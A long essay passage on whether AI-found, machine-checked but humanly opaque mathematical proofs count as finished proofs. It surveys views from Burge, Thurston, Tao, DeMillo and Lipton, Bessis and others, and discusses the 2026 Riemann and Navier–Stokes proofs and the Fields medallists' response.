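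*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) defends Burge's claim that Appel and Haken could rely on their computer in the same way. The computer did what they would have done themselves, only faster, and at any moment they could in principle have said which map it was working on and how. Burge contrasted this with a genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If she has always been right, her record is a good reason to believe her next claim, but it is the same kind of reason people have for trusting a weather forecaster.

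### Whether the replies cover a proof found by AI

An AI model is more like the genius than like Appel and Haken's program. Duede and Davey point out that nobody can say what procedure a trained neural network follows, so when it announces that a theorem is true, it gives only the kind of support a forecaster gives, however good its record. But if the AI also writes a formal proof, a simple program can check it line by line, as a patient person would. Mathematicians understand how the checker works, even if they understand neither the AI nor the proof. Duede and Davey conclude that mathematicians can then know the theorem a priori.

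So the reply also applies if an AI gives a complete formal proof of, for example, the Riemann hypothesis, but not if it only announces the result or gives a written argument that nobody has checked yet. Teller's reply applies to the formal proof too, since he required only that the computer use the same methods of proof as people.

Burge later gave up part of the theory behind his argument. According to Graham's *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (2018), Burge had claimed that people could sometimes know things a priori through what others told them, but had changed his mind by 2011. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* reports that he came to see the claim as a large mistake, because a listener must first perceive the words. A mathematician must likewise see the checker's verdict on a screen, so her knowledge of the theorem is probably at least slightly empirical.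 But the same is true of every theorem she has taken from a colleague or a textbook without working through the proof. Burge still held that people may accept what they are told without first proving that the source is reliable, provided they have no reason for doubt.

Tanswell and Berg reject this approach for AI. They argue that a proof from a language model can never give properly mathematical justification, even if the models become far more reliable and a person or a computer checks the result. They say reliability is not enough, and their example is the Miller–Rabin test. It can show that a large number is prime with a smaller chance of error than many published proofs have, yet mathematicians do not count it as a proof. Their main worry is that a language model may not be using the same concepts as the mathematicians who read it.

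This is a serious problem for a proof in ordinary prose, where a familiar word might be used in an unfamiliar sense. It is much less serious for a proof in Lean, because the kernel checks symbols by fixed rules, without interpreting them. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches what mathematicians intended. A correctly checked formal proof also leaves no chance of error, unlike the Miller–Rabin test, which can be wrong even when it runs perfectly. In that respect an AI's Lean proof is like the four-colour proof, which mathematicians accepted.

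The precedent is also weaker because people understood the overall argument of the earlier proofs. *The Science of Brute Force* calls the four-colour theorem "weakly human", since people devised and understood the division into cases and the computer only checked them. In the 2016 proof the computer chose the cases as well, but people could still see why ruling out all of them would settle the question. With the Riemann proof, mathematicians did not at first have even an outline of the main ideas. The earlier proofs are good evidence that mathematicians can accept a result without reading every step, but not that they can accept one without knowing its main ideas.

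### Knowing that without knowing why

Nguyen and Heule argue that people can know an answer is true, and use it, without knowing why it is true. Neither claims that checking an answer explains why it is true. Heule writes that automatic proofs provide "mainly facts" and few, if any, new insights, and he asks only that people not underestimate the facts. Duede could therefore join Davey in 2024 in defending a priori knowledge from opaque proofs, and still join De Toffoli two years later in calling the Riemann proof an empty triumph.

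A Sudoku puzzle needs at least 17 printed digits to have only one solution. The proof is a computer search that, according to *The Science of Brute Force*, ruled out about 5.5 billion cases. A puzzle-setter looking for a 16-digit puzzle can stop, though she can't learn from the search why the minimum is 17.

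## The view that an unexplained answer is unfinished

Many mathematicians think a correct answer is unfinished if nobody can explain it. The best-known statement of this view came decades before the AI proofs. In 1994 the geometer William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that mathematicians succeed when they help people "understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics".

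He thought it was a mistake to begin by asking how mathematicians prove theorems, because that question assumes that progress consists of theorems. He asked instead how they advance human understanding. People who are new to computers, he wrote, sometimes print out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then find that they wanted to understand something rather than have the list. He explained the quarrel over the four-colour theorem the same way. Few people doubted the computer's answer, but they still wanted to understand the proof.

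Thurston's main example of understanding is the derivative, which measures how fast something is changing. A student can picture it as the slope of a line that touches a curve, as the speed of a car at one instant, or as what the curve looks like under a more and more powerful microscope. Thurston lists seven such ways of thinking and sees no reason for the list to stop. Once someone writes them out as exact definitions, the differences between them start to disappear. A formal proof needs only one definition, so a reader can't tell which picture, if any, led to the argument.

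His best evidence came from his own early career, when he proved many theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers like the pages of a book. He assumed that other people wanted the answers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field and telling him that he was killing it, although plenty of interesting questions remained. He came to believe that "more than the knowledge, people want personal understanding", and his papers had given them little. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he tried to write down how he thought, and sent the notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people.

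But Thurston also blamed the exodus on how little credit he had left for others to earn, so we can't tell from his story how much of the damage came from poor explanations.

Writers on mathematics often quote Thurston, but Hanna and Larvor (2020), in *As Thurston Says*, object to drawing general conclusions from the remarks of famous mathematicians, whose opinions about proof vary and change. Thurston was also defending himself. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had cited one of his results in an article criticising speculative mathematics, and that he never fully published the proof.

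In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that understanding has levels. They thought Thurston had described what a teacher wants to give students, but that people who need to apply or extend a result have to work through a detailed proof. They also disputed his claim that written proofs are secondary. He had pointed out that experts believed Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn replied that the details were still inconclusive in December 1993, so the result was uncertain. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the proof the following year, which showed that the experts had been right about the ideas, though they could not have been sure until the details were in order.

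A proof in Lean verifies the details but doesn't give anybody the mastery that Jaffe and Quinn expected people to gain by working through them. Thurston welcomed attempts to formalise mathematics and said he did not want to weaken the standard of proof. He would therefore have had no reason to object to the check, but he would have asked what people learned from it.

### Tao's five goals

In his August 2026 essay, Tao starts with a simple goal for problem solving and revises it each time he finds it could be met by a result mathematicians don't want.

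1. **Solve as many open problems as possible.** Wrong solutions would seem to count, and every mathematician with a public email address already receives supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis.
2. **Check that the solutions are correct.** A proof can pass even if nobody understands it, including the people who prompted the AI. Websites that collect open problems already had dozens of AI-written submissions, and some of the submitters said they were not qualified to vouch for them.
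3. **Communicate the solutions clearly.** AI systems spell and format almost perfectly, but they often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new ideas.
4. **Have other mathematicians digest and accept them.** Authors can help by describing their insights and false starts, but they can't do the digesting for their readers.
5. **Make them part of the standard theory.** Mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, connect it to its neighbours and teach it to students, by which time it has "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this the slowest stage and the most valuable.

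He argues that pursuing the first goal used to be enough for mathematicians, because progress on one goal brought progress on the others. Someone who solved a hard problem had often invented a technique that others then learned, taught and applied elsewhere. The number of solved problems was therefore a fair guide to how well the whole subject was doing.

Tao expects AI to break this link, and he cites Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a town can judge its library fairly well by the number of loans until it starts paying the librarians per loan and they push picture books on every visitor. Tao argues that AI makes this problem worse in mathematics because generative AI is good at producing work that looks satisfactory whether or not it is, and because AI companies profit from successes that are easy to count and announce.

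Lean largely solves the problem of proofs that only look correct, because its kernel rejects them. But training an AI only to pass the check doesn't reward clarity. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, call the likely result "odorless" proofs. They compare an expert's first impression of an argument to a smell, because she can sense which step matters most, which steps are routine, and whether the strategy resembles others that have worked. They cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system whose solutions to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad passed a formal check but contained redundant and inexplicable steps.

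Better writing would help, but Tao thinks a proof can also be too polished to learn from. When people write a proof, they usually leave signs of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark, a change of notation or an unusually careful lemma. Readers can use these signs to see where to slow down. If an AI removes them, the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Tao reproduces a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered with frustrated notes when he was young. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through papers like that one.

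Readers other than Tao may have given up on the same page. Thurston's papers on foliations were difficult too, and he thought they drove students away. Tao distinguishes useful difficulty from typos and bad organisation, but a reader may struggle to tell them apart. Tao's complaint is about how current AI systems write, so it may not apply to later ones, which could learn to mark the hard steps.

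A more general objection is that most theorems that people prove never reach a textbook, so by the fifth goal almost all of mathematics is unfinished. The case against opaque proofs depends mainly on the third goal. Nearly every published human proof meets that goal for at least a few specialists, but the Riemann proof did not when the Lean community certified the code.

### Whether an opaque proof is a proof

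Tao calls an unexplained proof incomplete, which implies that there is something to complete. Other critics think such a proof has little value or is not a proof at all. To see the difference, suppose someone publishes a clear explanation of the Riemann proof next year.

- If the Lean code was not a proof, the person who explains it will be the first to prove the Riemann hypothesis.
- If it was a proof of little value, Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in 2026, and the explanation will make their proof worth having.
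- If it was a proof with work still to do, they proved the hypothesis and left part of the job to others, who will have done some of it.

De Toffoli and Duede come close to saying that the AI did not produce a proof. They argue that a proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Mathematicians trust one another about results outside their own fields, but in principle any of them can check the proof alone. They say this is possible only if people can grasp and share the proof. Their title puts the AI's "proof" in quotation marks, and the article's introduction describes their account as a "radical new definition".

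An obvious reply is that people who hold this view have redefined "proof". *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Stepan Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago. A proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, "A" and "if A, then B". The definition doesn't mention readers. Lean uses different rules, but a Lean proof clearly fits the spirit of this definition.

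Yet Nesterov also calls it "a convenient lie" that mathematicians worked this way. As far as he knows, nobody has ever submitted an article with proofs in strict Hilbert form. The word "proof" has therefore had both a formal and an everyday meaning for a century, which rarely mattered while people wrote the proofs. De Toffoli and Duede are defending the existing everyday meaning, not inventing a new one to keep AI out, but they can't use it to show that the formal meaning is wrong. Nesterov notes that people faced a similar choice about software. Everyone still calls a chess-playing neural network a program, even though nobody can say what chess insight it uses to beat a grandmaster.

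In the body of the article, De Toffoli and Duede call formal proofs "proofs" and accept that many people regard them as the ideal. They suggest that the sheer volume of AI code may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal. This proposal concerns what mathematicians should want, and it doesn't depend on who may use the word "proof".

Their argument about sharing ideas is stronger than their point about trust. Anyone with a suitable computer can run a checker on the Riemann proof without taking Alpöge's word for anything. But someone checking it by eye at a thousand lines an hour would need 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work, and might be satisfied with every line yet still have no idea to pass on to a colleague.

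### One bit

The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, write that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all". In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued against attempts to prove computer programs correct by machine. They held that people come to believe a theorem through a social process in which mathematicians read, criticise and generalise the proof and use its ideas in their own work. DeMillo and Lipton returned to the argument in November 2026, after OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once.

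Even if the software is flawless and the formal statement is exactly right, they ask, "So what?" They say that a machine-checked proof transmits a single bit of information, verified or not verified, and that a graduate student can't take a technique from it to try on another problem. If she gets no new way of thinking from the proof, its usefulness is "effectively zero", and humanity gains no more insight than from knowing that a computer can calculate π to a trillion digits. They criticise Tao for treating such proofs as merely undigested.

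The checker's verdict is one bit, but the Lean file it checks contains the whole argument, in a form that is very hard to read. People can try to extract the ideas from the file, though they may not succeed. Google's zero-knowledge proof about quantum circuits, by contrast, hid almost everything except the fact that the circuits existed.

A single yes-or-no answer can also be very useful, as with a smoke alarm. DeMillo and Lipton try to answer this objection in advance. They write that nobody goes through the literature deleting the word "if", and that a theorem beginning "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" is valid whether or not it is. This is correct, but nobody can rely on such a theorem's conclusion until someone proves the hypothesis, so a verdict on the hypothesis is still very useful to anyone who needs that conclusion.

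So an opaque proof establishes that something is true but fails at another of a proof's jobs, which is to teach people why. In their 1979 argument, DeMillo and Lipton treat the teaching as essential, as they must to say that an opaque proof fails to function as a proof. Many mathematicians who cite the four-colour theorem evidently don't consider it essential.

### A proof of little value

The philosopher James Weatherall and the mathematician Jesse Wolfson avoid most of the quarrel over the word by asking how well a proof does the various jobs mathematicians need proofs to do, which they call its epistemic value. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026), they argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for epistemic value.

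People who hold this view say a theorem has to be interesting as well as correct. A computer could produce correct proofs about the sums of random forty-digit numbers, but no mathematician would learn anything from them. On this view, a proof should also show why the theorem is true by connecting it to things people already understand.

They argue that mathematics can be valuable without being correct, and use Henri Poincaré's mistakes as an example. In 1895 he set out to found a new field, now called algebraic topology, in a paper so full of errors that he wrote five supplements to it. He claimed that a certain test would always recognise a three-dimensional sphere. Then he found a space that passed the test but was not such a sphere, and this led him to what became the Poincaré conjecture. His false claim has done more for mathematics than most correct proofs, since research that grew out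 of the conjecture earned three Fields Medals, one of them Thurston's, and a fourth that the winner declined.

Weatherall and Wolfson accept that "proof" implies success, so a failed proof is not a proof. They anticipate the objection that they have changed the subject from proofs to everything else mathematicians do. They reply that people use "proof" for both an activity, which includes finding definitions and testing conjectures, and the resulting text. They think the value lies in the activity, which a machine that produces only the text has skipped.

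The objection that this argument redefines a word does little to weaken it, because someone can call the Lean code a proof and still ask what it is worth. But they go too far in claiming that a proof no human can understand does "not contribute to the activity mathematicians are engaged in". They allow that one may value knowing a theorem is true because it helps prove others, and proving theorems is part of that activity. The examples support only the weaker conclusion that an opaque proof is worth much less than a clear one.

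Their reply to a reviewer also implies that an opaque proof with little value today could have a lot once people have worked on it. The reviewer asked whether a well-written AI proof would be worth more than a proof by a lone genius who never shared it. They agreed that it would, but only because mathematicians could engage with the AI proof and develop new ideas. This puts them closer to Tao than their strongest sentences suggest.

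Everyone on this side of the argument relies on the word "understanding", but nobody has a settled definition of it. An article in Boston Review lists several recent attempts by philosophers to define it, including as reconstructing the plan behind a proof and as having the abilities to carry out the reasoning. Weatherall and Wolfson assume that the idea is clear enough. It probably is clear enough to say that nobody understood the Riemann proof in November. In closer cases, people will disagree about whether Tao's third goal has been met, and no program can settle the disagreement.

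### The theorem economy

In the second of the two replies to the Fields medallists that Proofs and Prompts published in September, postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan completely agrees that mathematics is about understanding. But he argues that universities have rewarded mathematicians for theorems. Hiring committees judge young researchers by their publication lists, and departments count papers and citations. He finds it strange that mathematicians rewarded one another for output for decades and now blame machines for being "extraordinarily efficient" at it.

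David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, had offered an explanation in April in *The fall of the theorem economy*. He argues that mathematicians create value mainly by inventing concepts, but that the profession rewards them only for theorems. This worked for a very long time because proving a hard theorem nearly always required a new concept. AI can now prove such theorems without new concepts, which makes mathematicians' careers another case of Goodhart's law.

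His own career is an example, since a committee that counted only hard proofs would have missed his best work. He made his name by solving a classical problem, and the solution depended on a definition from a paper he never submitted to a journal. That paper also contains the theorem he rates as his second best, which was "shockingly easy to prove" once he had the right definitions and had worked out the preliminaries.

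Bessis says that opaque proofs, even correct ones, are not "accretive", so other mathematicians can't build on them. Early in 2026 a company called Math Inc produced a 200,000-line Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning work on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. This angered volunteers from the Mathlib community, who had already spent years on the same project. The company's code had no clean set of definitions and lemmas that others could use, and nobody would get credit for tidying it up. Only the code was opaque, since people already understood Viazovska's theorems, but that made it useless to the library. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into two layers: Mathlib, which people can follow, and "Mathslop", a store of results known to be true through proofs that no human has understood.

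He doesn't dismiss the second layer. If spending ten billion dollars on computing the equations of plasma brought fusion power sooner, he would consider the money well spent, even if nobody understood the mathematics for another century or two. Engineers could build a power station with only the answer. He would not say the same about the Riemann hypothesis, because he thinks the point of pure mathematics is to change how people think.

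In the same essay he imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, and asked what mathematicians would say. He feared that those who talked about understanding would sound like sore losers, and admitted that "right now, it looks like an excuse". He did not expect exactly this scenario, but it happened seven months later, with a proof more than eight times as long.

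There is good evidence that mathematicians wanted understanding before machines began competing with them. Thurston complained about the emphasis on credit for theorems in 1994, when no machine was competing for it. DeMillo and Lipton point out that mathematicians greatly admire new proofs of theorems already known to be true, such as the elementary proof of the prime number theorem that Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found half a century after the first proof. But many mathematicians looked down on the people who spread understanding. Bessis quotes G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds".

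Doğan's criticism therefore explains why an opaque proof may stay unfinished, but it doesn't show that the proof is finished. A young mathematician who spends two years explaining an AI's proof may produce only one expository paper, and a committee that counts new theorems won't count it.

Doğan also asks why we should assume that AI will become very good at proving theorems but stay poor at understanding them. Weatherall and Wolfson consider an AI that writes textbooks, records lectures and answers questions about its own discoveries, and they agree that it could help people as a good teacher does. A proof that came with such a teacher could be a complete success by Thurston's measure, provided people learned from it.

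## The view that hard puzzles should be left to people

Suppose an AI solves a famous problem and explains the solution so well that any mathematician who wants to can understand it. The answer would be complete, but some people would still be sorry that a machine had found it. They might be sorry for the person who would have solved it, for future mathematicians, or for the field and everyone who relies on it. Each of these worries rests on a different argument, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

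### Helicopters to the summit

The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult process that a person carries out competently and that ends in some product. The product can be worthless. Standing on top of Mount Everest has no value in itself, but climbing the mountain is a great achievement, while reaching the summit by helicopter is hardly one at all.

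Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most adults. Because an achievement also requires competence, winning the lottery does not count, and neither does succeeding at something hard while badly confused about what one is doing. Luck can still play a part, since the development of penicillin involved plenty of it and still counts as an achievement. Epoché Magazine's *How to Drive a Car* quotes Bradford's requirement that to achieve something you must "know what you’re doing" and have the right sort of understanding of the final product.

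Bradford uses perfectionism to explain why difficulty, which people usually try to avoid, can make something better. Perfectionism is the theory that a good life consists of exercising the abilities most characteristic of human beings. Doing something difficult exercises the will, and doing it competently exercises reason. An achievement is therefore good for the person who achieves it, even if nobody else benefits.

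Suppose someone types the statement of an open problem into an AI and finds a correct proof on her screen the next morning. The problem may have been extremely hard for the AI, but she did none of that work. If she can't follow the proof, she also lacks the right understanding of the product.

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm have used a modified version of Bradford's theory to criticise automation at work. They call the loss of opportunities for achievement an "achievement gap". To judge how great an achievement is, they look at four things:

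- how valuable the result is
- how much the person contributed to it, other than by luck
- what it cost her in effort, time and stress
- whether she chose to do it.

They argue that automation tends to reduce the first three. Even for people who direct a machine, there can be a gap between what it achieves and what they can take credit for. The designers of AlphaGo did not work out the moves with which it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and some of those moves surprised them. A person who only runs the program has less to be proud of than the designers do, because she did not build it.

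A mathematician could achieve something by spending a year working out how an AI's proof works. But Danaher and Nyholm compare people who look after machines to a touring musician's road crew, who make the concert possible but don't perform. Mathematicians who explain AI proofs may come to feel like a road crew. The comparison is a little unfair to them, since explaining a proof takes much of the same skill as finding one.

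The argument from achievement is as follows.

1. Achievements make people's lives better.
2. Someone who solves a hard problem achieves something, and someone who gets the solution from a machine does not.
3. Once a machine has solved a problem, people can no longer achieve anything by solving it.

If all three premises are true, a machine that solves a problem takes something from the people who would have solved it. The third premise is the weakest, and Bradford's own examples count against it. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay did not stop later climbers from achieving something on Everest. People also bake bread and brew beer at home when they could easily buy better, which Bradford takes as a sign that they value difficulty for its own sake. A mathematician who ignores the AI's proof and finds her own has done work that is just as difficult and competent.

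Danaher and Nyholm's version gives the third premise more support because they count the value of the result. A second proof of a known theorem is usually worth less than the first, so a mathematician who finds the second proof still achieves something, but less than if she had found it first.

*The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) finds two claims in Danaher and Nyholm's work. The weak claim is that automation may create achievement gaps, and the strong claim is that it may leave people with fewer possible achievements on balance. An AI that proves a theorem creates a gap for anyone who was about to prove it. Whether mathematicians end up with fewer achievements overall depends on what they do instead, and on whether machines take that over too.

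### Only one person can be first

Many researchers would mind very much if somebody had already proved their theorem, unlike home bakers, who don't mind that somebody has baked bread before. In *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, Hampshire, who is at the start of a career in mathematics, describes the prospect of losing discovery to AI as a spiritual crisis. Hampshire had heard older colleagues say that people would still be able to learn, teach and appreciate the proofs that AI finds, and even go on writing proofs for fun.

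Hampshire thinks this misses the point, because discovery gives mathematics its almost religious quality for many who do it. Hampshire compares the future mathematician to an author who may never write again but is welcome to comment on other people's books. Even learning old mathematics, Hampshire adds, means following a path that another person once found. A student following a path found by a machine has no such companion.

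This gives a different argument.

1. Finding out something that nobody knew is better for a person than working out something already known.
2. Each problem can be solved for the first time only once.
3. Machines will get to so many problems first that people will have few discoveries left to make.

Those who come later have the most to lose. A mathematician who retires in 2026 has already made her discoveries, but a child who would have become a mathematician in 2045 may never make one if machines solve the hard problems first.

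The second premise is true whoever solves the problem. After Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, nobody else could be the first to prove it, but nobody accused him of wronging them. If an AI had proved it first, Wiles would have missed a discovery, and everyone else would be where they are now. So a single machine solution deprives at most one person of a discovery, and it deprives nobody if people would never have found the answer. The loss becomes serious only if machines solve nearly everything. Hampshire imagines a world like this, in which any theorem you set out to prove already has a hundred wonderful proofs. That seemed less far-fetched after OpenAI released hundreds of results in October than it had in August.

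Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, considered such a life in his 2008 essay *Amputation of Destiny*. His example is the Culture, a fictional society in the novels of Iain M. Banks. Its citizens are healthy, beautiful and rich, and live for about four hundred years. Enormously intelligent machines called Minds run the Culture. If a citizen wants something, she asks a Mind how to get it, and the Mind helps her instead of telling her to work it out for herself.

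Yudkowsky asks whether you would want the Minds around if you could have the same health, wealth and freedom without them. He expects many people to say no, because they would rather be the main characters in their own story. He finds the same fault in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, in which four children go to war against a witch. The lion Aslan defeats her, and he could have led the army without them. A mathematician is in the children's position if an AI could prove a small lemma in a second but leaves it for her to prove.

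The Culture also has extremely complicated games, but Yudkowsky doesn't think they solve the problem, because nothing lasting depends on who wins. He writes that the Minds don't need the humans, "and yet the humans need to be needed". The good works that the Culture carries out elsewhere don't solve the problem either, in his view, because the Minds could do them better and faster.

This complaint is wider than Hampshire's. A good teacher is needed even if she discovers nothing, and a person can make a discovery without being needed if an AI would have made it soon afterward. If Yudkowsky is right, leaving a few problems for people to solve first would not be enough, because they would know that someone had left the problems for them.

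He accepted that some beings could be more intelligent than humans, and he wanted people themselves to grow gradually more intelligent until they became something like Minds. In the meantime, he thought, superintelligent machines should stay out of the activities in which people compete, or else people should have different emotions, so that they don't mind being outclassed.

The weakest premise in the argument from discovery is its first, that being first matters so much. Suppose a mathematician spends five years proving a theorem and then learns that someone published it in an obscure journal in 1961. Her work felt just as it would have if she had been first, and the earlier proof doesn't change that. She will still be disappointed, which suggests that she wanted to be first and not only to feel that she was. But she might well say that the five years were worth it.

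People differ on this, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove either side wrong. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay complained that he had only listed his intuitions. Another told him to go and live in a world where he was needed if he liked, "but please send me to the Culture". Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know how to argue about people's most basic preferences except by describing the possibilities and seeing which ones they want. If he is right, the argument from discovery has little force for a reader who would happily move to the Culture.

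### What people learn by getting stuck

Achievements and discoveries require success, and most attempts on hard problems fail, but a failed attempt can still be worth making. Someone who spends an hour on a Sudoku and gives up may have noticed that two squares in a row can only hold a 4 and a 7, so no other square in that row can hold either. She can use that method on tomorrow's puzzle, and she would not have learned it if she had looked up the solution after five minutes.

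Research works in a similar way. Tao, in *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, says that one goal of a research project is to make its authors and readers better at solving problems. Nobody used to state this goal, because anyone who tried to solve a problem learned from what worked and what didn't. He thinks researchers who use AI tools may now produce a theorem without getting better at mathematics.

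In *The Wandering Must Continue*, Park (2026), a mathematician at the University of Sydney, lists some of what a graduate student learns besides theorems. The student learns to be suspicious of her own reasoning, to check an argument even when it feels right, and to be grateful when someone finds her mistake. She can pick up all of these habits while working on a problem she never solves. Park says it takes ten to fifteen years to train a mathematician, mostly by example.

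The argument from learning has four premises.

1. Working on hard problems builds skill, even when the attempt fails.
2. People will go on needing that skill.
3. Nothing else builds it as well.
4. People will do much less of this work if a machine can give them the answer.

The fourth is the least secure, because it is a prediction about how people will behave. A problem is still good practice after somebody has solved it. Students have always learned from exercises whose answers their teachers knew, and many textbooks print the answers at the back. But students need to try the exercise before they look at the answer, and we would need evidence about students to know whether they will.

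A research student has a harder choice than a schoolchild, because her thesis normally has to contain something new. If an AI solves her problem in her third year, she keeps the skill she has built but may lose the thesis. Her university could prevent much of this harm by changing its degree requirements, without stopping the AI.

One might also doubt the second premise. Few people regret that engineers no longer learn the slide rule, and people might not regret losing mathematical skill either if machines did all the mathematics anyone needed. Park answers that somebody with training still has to decide what to prove and recognise whether a formal statement means what people intended. If so, the skill matters to many people besides the student who acquires it.

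### The Navier–Stokes announcement

Mathematicians' worries about the effect on their whole field became acute in September 2026, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The problem was whether, under these equations, a smoothly flowing fluid can develop a singularity, a point where the flow becomes infinitely fast. Like the Riemann hypothesis, it is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems.

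Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the solution to an approach that Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years without AI. They combined an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved flow, into a single flow with a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. But they had to push the fluid with a force that was not smooth, which the prize problem did not allow.

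Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, began working with Alpöge to extend this approach using several AI models. Progress was slow for most of a year. In August they obtained a proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and by 22 August they had checked it in Lean. Buckmaster called the AI's first version "the most horrendous I have ever read". They planned to make the proof readable before announcing it.

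Before they had finished, OpenAI heard about their progress. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that, according to the company, its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. On 1 September they set a new internal model to work on the remaining ones. The rumours were wrong about Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had not quite solved a Millennium problem. But about 10,000 AI agents (copies of the model working together) produced a solution to Navier–Stokes in 88 hours. Putting the proof into Lean took another 17 hours, and the whole effort cost several million dollars.

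Buckmaster rushed out his and Alpöge's results just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its own twelve hours later. Buckmaster apologised for one of his papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop", and blamed outside pressure for its condition.

The two sides then disagreed publicly about what had happened. Buckmaster and Alpöge had typed drafts into OpenAI's models, and Buckmaster asked whether the company had benefited from them. He said he did not know and was not accusing anyone. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. It also reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI focused on solutions with an outside force only after it learned of his work. The company accepts that the pair were first to the Euler result but claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself.

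Martínez-Zoroa had come closer to a solution than almost anyone, but neither he nor Córdoba will now be the first to solve the problem. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," he told Quanta Magazine, adding that he was very happy for Buckmaster. His earlier theorems are still his achievements, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called him and Córdoba the heroes of the story.

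### The medallists' declaration

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medallists published the declaration that Nguyen and Doğan replied to. Tao (2026), who signed it, posted it on his blog under the title *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. He had been optimistic about AI for years. Howlett (2026) notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier.

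The medallists write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They compare famous problems to landmarks and lighthouses that help mathematicians tell how far their understanding has come. Like Tao in his August essay, they say that solving such a problem used to bring new ideas, which others then digested and taught. They call students and ideas the profession's most precious resources, and say that supervisors often choose a student's problem mainly to develop her skills.

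AI companies, on the other hand, use problems to show how good their models are. The medallists say that the companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, pick out the new ideas or credit earlier work. They warn that mass-producing "true/false" statements "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They add that ideas found by AI will never become fully part of mathematics unless mathematicians are willing to look after them.

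Tao had given a more specific warning a few days before, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). He said that people were mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion", and that these might become scarce. He also concluded from the Navier–Stokes affair that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has had time to develop. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves, which would reverse centuries of open science.

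Suppose a researcher has half an idea in June and a conference in July. In the past she would have talked about it, because someone in the audience might have supplied the other half, and a rival would have needed months to overtake her. Now an AI company could finish the work by the weekend. Most half-ideas will never interest an AI company, but she can't be sure about hers, and she loses very little by keeping quiet. If all researchers reason this way, their talks will contain nothing worth discussing.

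The medallists' and Tao's concerns can be put together as one argument.

1. The purpose of mathematics is understanding, and open problems are a means to it.
2. Problems lead to understanding because people work on them for a long time, share unfinished ideas and train students on them.
3. AI companies that race to solve problems use up the good ones without producing much understanding.
4. The race also gives mathematicians a reason to hide their unfinished ideas.

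If these premises are true, mathematics will produce more theorems and less understanding. Not everyone in the field will accept the first premise, that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But Thurston argued for it long before today's AI systems existed, and Nguyen accepts it even though he disagrees with the medallists about opaque proofs.

The third premise is the weakest. An AI's solution can lead to understanding, as it did when human experts unpacked the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Solved problems also tend to suggest new ones. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution relies on an outside force, for instance, so it left open whether a fluid can develop a singularity without such a force. Tao's comparison with mining is accurate only if machines use up good problems faster than mathematicians can find new ones. That could happen, given how many problems AI solved in the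 autumn of 2026, but it depends on how quickly people can learn from the solutions.

The fourth premise has better support, since OpenAI says that rumours prompted its effort. This gives mathematicians a reason to be more secretive, though one case doesn't show that they have become so. Secrecy would hurt the AI companies too. Both teams relied heavily on ideas that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published before they had a complete solution, and neither team could have started from those ideas if the pair had kept them secret.

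In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) calls theorems the "residue" of mathematical work. Like Thurston, he thinks the real product is understanding, and he adds that every generation has to rebuild it for itself rather than copy it from a file. He thinks mathematicians should worry less about machines proving theorems than about universities and governments no longer paying for this rebuilding. On his view, Hampshire's loss is real but secondary, and mathematics could survive it.

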